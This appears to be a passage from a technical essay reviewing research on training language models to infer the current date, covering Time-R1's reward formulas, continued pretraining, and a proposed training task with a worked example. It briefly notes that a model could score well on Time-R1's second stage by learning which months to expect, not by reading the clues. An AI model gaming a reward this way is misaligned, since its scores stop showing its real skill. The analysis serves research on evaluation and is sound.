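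Fine-tuning can also make a model answer as of a past year. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned to 2010 scored 2.8 times as high on that year's answers as the unadjusted model. Fine-tuning worked best for 2019, and it also worked better for 2010 and 2015 than for 2022. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the training text contains less information about recent years.

Ordinary fine-tuning data can accidentally shift the year that a model's answers reflect. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on Natural Questions, a general set of questions from Google searches, its answers moved towards 2017, probably because people wrote the answers in that set around then. Training on TAQA questions with answers from random years did not move the model to a recent year. The year-shifted fine-tuning in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* also shifted the year that models state.

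The scores are now out of date, but the adaptive method is still the closest anyone has come to training a model to settle a date before it answers. The model settles on the year of its own latest information. A reader can compare that year with the calendar, but the model has no information about how much time has passed since then. A Llama 2 fine-tuned to 2022 would still answer for 2022 if someone used it in 2026. The researchers scored only the text after "the answer is", so the results do not show how often the model named the right year.

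### Rewarding correct dates

Reinforcement learning can score a model's date and its answer separately. *Time-R1* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. It used headlines and summaries of *New York Times* articles from 2016 to 2023 for four tasks: dating an event, estimating the time between two events, putting three events in order, and filling in a missing month or year. In the last three, the model had to date each event before answering.

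The reward for a date falls with the error. If Δ is the error in months, the model gets

R_date = exp(−αΔ)

with α usually 0.1, so a date that is one month off earns 0.90 and one that is a year off earns 0.30. On harder questions, the researchers started with a gentler α of 0.07, so that the model still earned something for a poor first attempt.

For the time between two events, the reward combines the two dates with the stated interval and then multiplies the result by a penalty for contradictions:

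R = (0.25 R₁ + 0.25 R₂ + 0.5 R_interval) × exp(−0.1 × mismatch)

The mismatch is the number of months by which the model's stated interval differs from the gap between its own two dates. Suppose a model correctly dates two events to January 2020 and January 2021, then says they were 17 months apart. The dates earn full marks and the interval earns 0.61, so the part in brackets is 0.80. The five-month mismatch then reduces the reward to 0.49.

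After this training, the model's average score on the four tasks rose from 0.24 to about 0.65, roughly the same as DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 200 times larger. DeepSeek-R1, which is also larger than the trained model and reasons before answering, scored 0.69.

In a second stage, the model had to date news from August 2024 to February 2025, after its training data ended. It scored 0.778, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 0.750, but this test is much weaker evidence. Under the paper's scoring formula, always answering "July 2024" would score about 0.78 if the articles were spread evenly over the seven months, and always answering "November 2024" would score about 0.95. The second stage used only articles dated from January 2024 to February 2025, real for the first seven months and synthetic for the rest. The model could therefore have learned roughly which months to expect without getting much better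 at reading the clues.

The reward also gives no credit for expressing uncertainty. The model must answer with one month and loses points if it declines, so it never learns to report that a headline could come from any of three years.

Time-R1 trains a model to date documents, a skill it needs for estimating the current date because the date of a document in the conversation is a clue to today's date. But Liu and colleagues didn't test whether their model could estimate the current date. Other reinforcement learning work on time doesn't seem to fill this gap either. *Memory-T1* (2025) trains assistants to select memories from earlier sessions, and it rewards several levels of consistency in time. Das notes that earlier work mostly treats time as content, such as dated facts and the order of events. But the date of the conversation is part of the model's situation, and the training data rarely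 includes it.

### Continuing pretraining on newer text

Another approach is to keep training the model on recent text, so that its knowledge ends later and it has less elapsed time to estimate. The model is still trained to predict the next token, with no reward specific to dates.

The main difficulty is that new training can overwrite old knowledge. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly web crawls in order, from May 2013 to July 2024. Models trained at each step on only the newest month forgot much of the older web. Mixing in older text largely prevented this, and the best such method nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years while using 2.6 times less computing. Older text helped with mathematics but made models worse on PyTorch, a programming library that changes quickly, so the right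 amount depends on the subject. The researchers measured most of this by perplexity, which is weak evidence of whether a model gives the current answer when asked.

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages collected after each model's cutoff, then tested them on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about the news. Scores on events after the old cutoff rose in five of the six models, by an average of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on earlier events also rose, probably because new crawls contain many old pages.

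These averages don't show that the models also lost some previously correct answers, about 0.6 for each new one they gained across all the training runs. Average scores on 13 general benchmarks still stayed within 0.01 of the originals. The update also took fairly little training. Six billion tokens of carefully selected text worked about as well as 40 billion tokens of lower-quality text, and most of the gain came in the first third of training.

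Neither study checked which year the updated models took as the present. The year implied by a model's verb tenses would probably change, since it changed in OLMo 2 when the pretraining text changed. The year a model gives when asked might stay the same, since Öncel and colleagues fine-tuned two of their updated models on Tulu 3, a version of the example answers that taught OLMo 2 to reply "2023". A developer who updates a model's knowledge should also update the dates in its fine-tuning examples.

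### A training task that combines the parts

The methods so far suggest a task that trains the whole sequence, from clues to date to answer. Each training example would work like this:

1. Pick a hidden current date from the period in which people are likely to use the model.
2. Write a prompt that fits that date. Some prompts state the date, some contain clues such as a recently saved file, some contain misleading dates such as the end of a lease, and some have nothing.
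3. Ask a question whose answer depends on the date.
4. Have the model write its estimate, with a probability for each year, and then its answer.
5. Score the estimate and the answer.

One possible reward adds three parts. Let d be the hidden date, q(d) the probability the model gave to its year, and d̂ the year the model considered most likely:

reward = ln q(d) + [answer valid on d] + w × [answer valid in d̂]

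Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first part is the log loss for date estimates with its sign reversed, so it rewards honest probabilities. The last part checks that the answer follows from the estimate, much like the mismatch penalty in Time-R1.

Suppose a model's data ends in June 2026, the hidden date is 10 May 2027, and the prompt mentions a file saved in January 2027. The user asks for the age of someone born on 1 January 1990, which is 37. With w set to 1, four possible replies would score as follows:

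| Probability given to 2027 | Most likely year | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 2027 | 37 | 1.87 |
| 87.5% | 2027 | 36 | −0.13 |
| 9% | 2026 | 37 | −1.41 |
| 9% | 2026 | 36 | −1.41 |

If the reward covered only the answer, the first and third replies would score the same, even though the model in the third ignored the file and got the age right by luck. If it covered only the date, the second reply would score as well as the first. The weight w should probably be smaller than 1, because when two years look almost equally likely, a large w would push the model toward naming whichever year makes the question easier.

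The developer also needs correct answers for the hidden dates. A model that finishes training in August 2026 needs practice with 2027, but at that point nobody knows who will hold a given office in 2027. Questions about ages and court deadlines avoid this problem because their answers can be calculated once the date is known. For other facts, the prompt can supply an invented record with start and end dates, and the model has to pick the row that covers the hidden date. The developer can also use real facts by training an older model whose cutoff is already a few years back, but would then have to check that the skill carries over to a new model.

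Training questions should be about facts the model already knows, which is how Zhao and colleagues selected theirs. Otherwise the reward would penalize the model for not knowing a fact as if it had got the date wrong.

The hidden dates also have to vary widely, or the model will learn to give the same date every time, as it could have in the second stage of Time-R1. A fixed date is the right answer when the prompt has no clues, provided it matches the way people use the model. When there are clues, the model's estimate should be more accurate than that fixed date, and a test should measure by how much.

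Researchers have tested most of the ingredients in some form:

| Part of the task | What researchers have tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Answering for a given year | Dhingra and colleagues trained on dated text | The same training at the scale of current commercial models |
| Estimating a date from clues | Liu and colleagues rewarded dates for news events | Estimating the date of the conversation |
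| Writing a date before the answer | Zhao and colleagues had the model name the year of its latest knowledge | Naming the current date, with a range |
| Scoring both | Liu and colleagues scored event dates and answers together | Scoring probabilities over possible dates |

Some evidence suggests the combination would work. Llama 2 could infer a year from five example answers, and reasoning before answering reduced Qwen3.5-35B's confusion over collection dates. But nobody seems to have trained models on the most important step, which is going from "my data ends in June 2026" to "it is probably 2027".

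### Putting the date in the prompt instead

Most developers are better off adding a line with today's date to the prompt than training a model to estimate it. The line takes about ten tokens, works as soon as they add it, and gives the exact day, which training cannot do. An estimate that is right seven times out of nine is less reliable.

Training a model to estimate the date is mainly useful when nobody supplies it, such as when a program calls the model through an API and leaves the date out. The program's developer may not know that the date is missing, so only the company that trains the model can help. The company could also add the date automatically, but some developers object to that, as the complaints about OpenAI's inserted lines showed.

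The second half of the task, answering for a given date, is useful even when the prompt states the date, so the two halves can be judged separately. A developer with limited time should probably start with examples that state a date and ask a question that depends on it.

A different proposal is to train the model on documents about its situation after release. The documents would explain that people will use the model for months or years after its training data ends, that search results will mention events and products it has never come across, and that these unfamiliar results do not mean it is reading fiction or being tested. The documents do not need to give today's date, so the developer can write them before release, and they stay true for as long as anyone uses the model.

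Such documents would address Gemini 3's mistake more directly than practice with dates does. The experiments by Slocum and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a fact from many generated documents, and this fact has the advantage of being true. But a model that has read about the delay might not account for it when answering. It might explain correctly that its knowledge is out of date and then subtract a birth year from 2026 when it is 2027. The documents and the practice task would therefore complement each other. A developer could compare them by training one copy of a model on the documents, another on the practice task, and a third on both.

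A more elaborate version would train a separate adapter for each period and switch to a new one every month. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original weights. Experiments by Öncel and colleagues suggest this is technically feasible. In Llama 3.2 3B, adapters raised the score on events after the cutoff from 0.484 to as much as 0.534, close to the 0.540 from full training. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier work in which models fine-tuned on neighbouring periods had similar weights, so researchers could blend the weights of two models to cover a period in between.

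A monthly adapter that only supplies the current month does the same job as a line in the prompt, but it takes much more work and is less precise. It would be worthwhile if it also added new facts or changed behavior that a prompt doesn't affect, such as verb tense. It wouldn't help a copy of the model that someone downloaded and never updated.

### When the stated date does not drive the answer

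A model that writes "it is probably 2027" will not necessarily answer as if it were 2027, though all these methods depend on it doing so. The models Su and colleagues tested sometimes noted in their reasoning that an appointment's date had passed, then treated the appointment as upcoming. OLMo 2 hardly changed its verb tenses even after fine-tuning with a dated prompt.

The evidence is better for years in the question itself. Experiments by Niwa and colleagues show that such a year helps determine the model's answer. But they used only the four best-scoring models they tried, and only questions those models already answered correctly, so the results don't show how often the year fails to have this effect.

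Rewarding consistency helps, but it doesn't ensure that a model works out its dates before the interval between them. During Time-R1's training, the model's stated intervals increasingly agreed with its dates. It may have calculated the intervals from the dates, or it may have settled on an interval early and chosen dates to fit, since the reward is the same either way.

Editing the estimate would show whether the model uses it. If a model has written that it is probably 2027, a researcher could change the year to 2029 and let the model continue from there. If the model was going to say that someone born on 1 January 1990 is 37, it should now say 39. If it still says 37, its answer did not depend on the written estimate. *ChronoState* runs related tests on a model that receives the elapsed time as a hidden number, altering the number to see whether the model's choice of action depends on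 it. Nobody seems to have run the test on a date that a model estimated for itself.

Developers could also use the same edit in training. In some examples, they would replace the model's estimate with another plausible date and reward the answer that is valid for the new date. The model would then have to use the estimate to earn the reward. However, a model that has learned to follow whatever date is written down may also follow a false one from a user. Editing only the model's own estimate, and including examples in which a user's date conflicts with better evidence, should limit this risk.

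Some of the test questions should have answers that never change, such as the capital of France. If the model's answers to these questions change with the year, it has learned to change its answer whenever the date changes. This is a different mistake from ignoring the date, and just as bad for the user.
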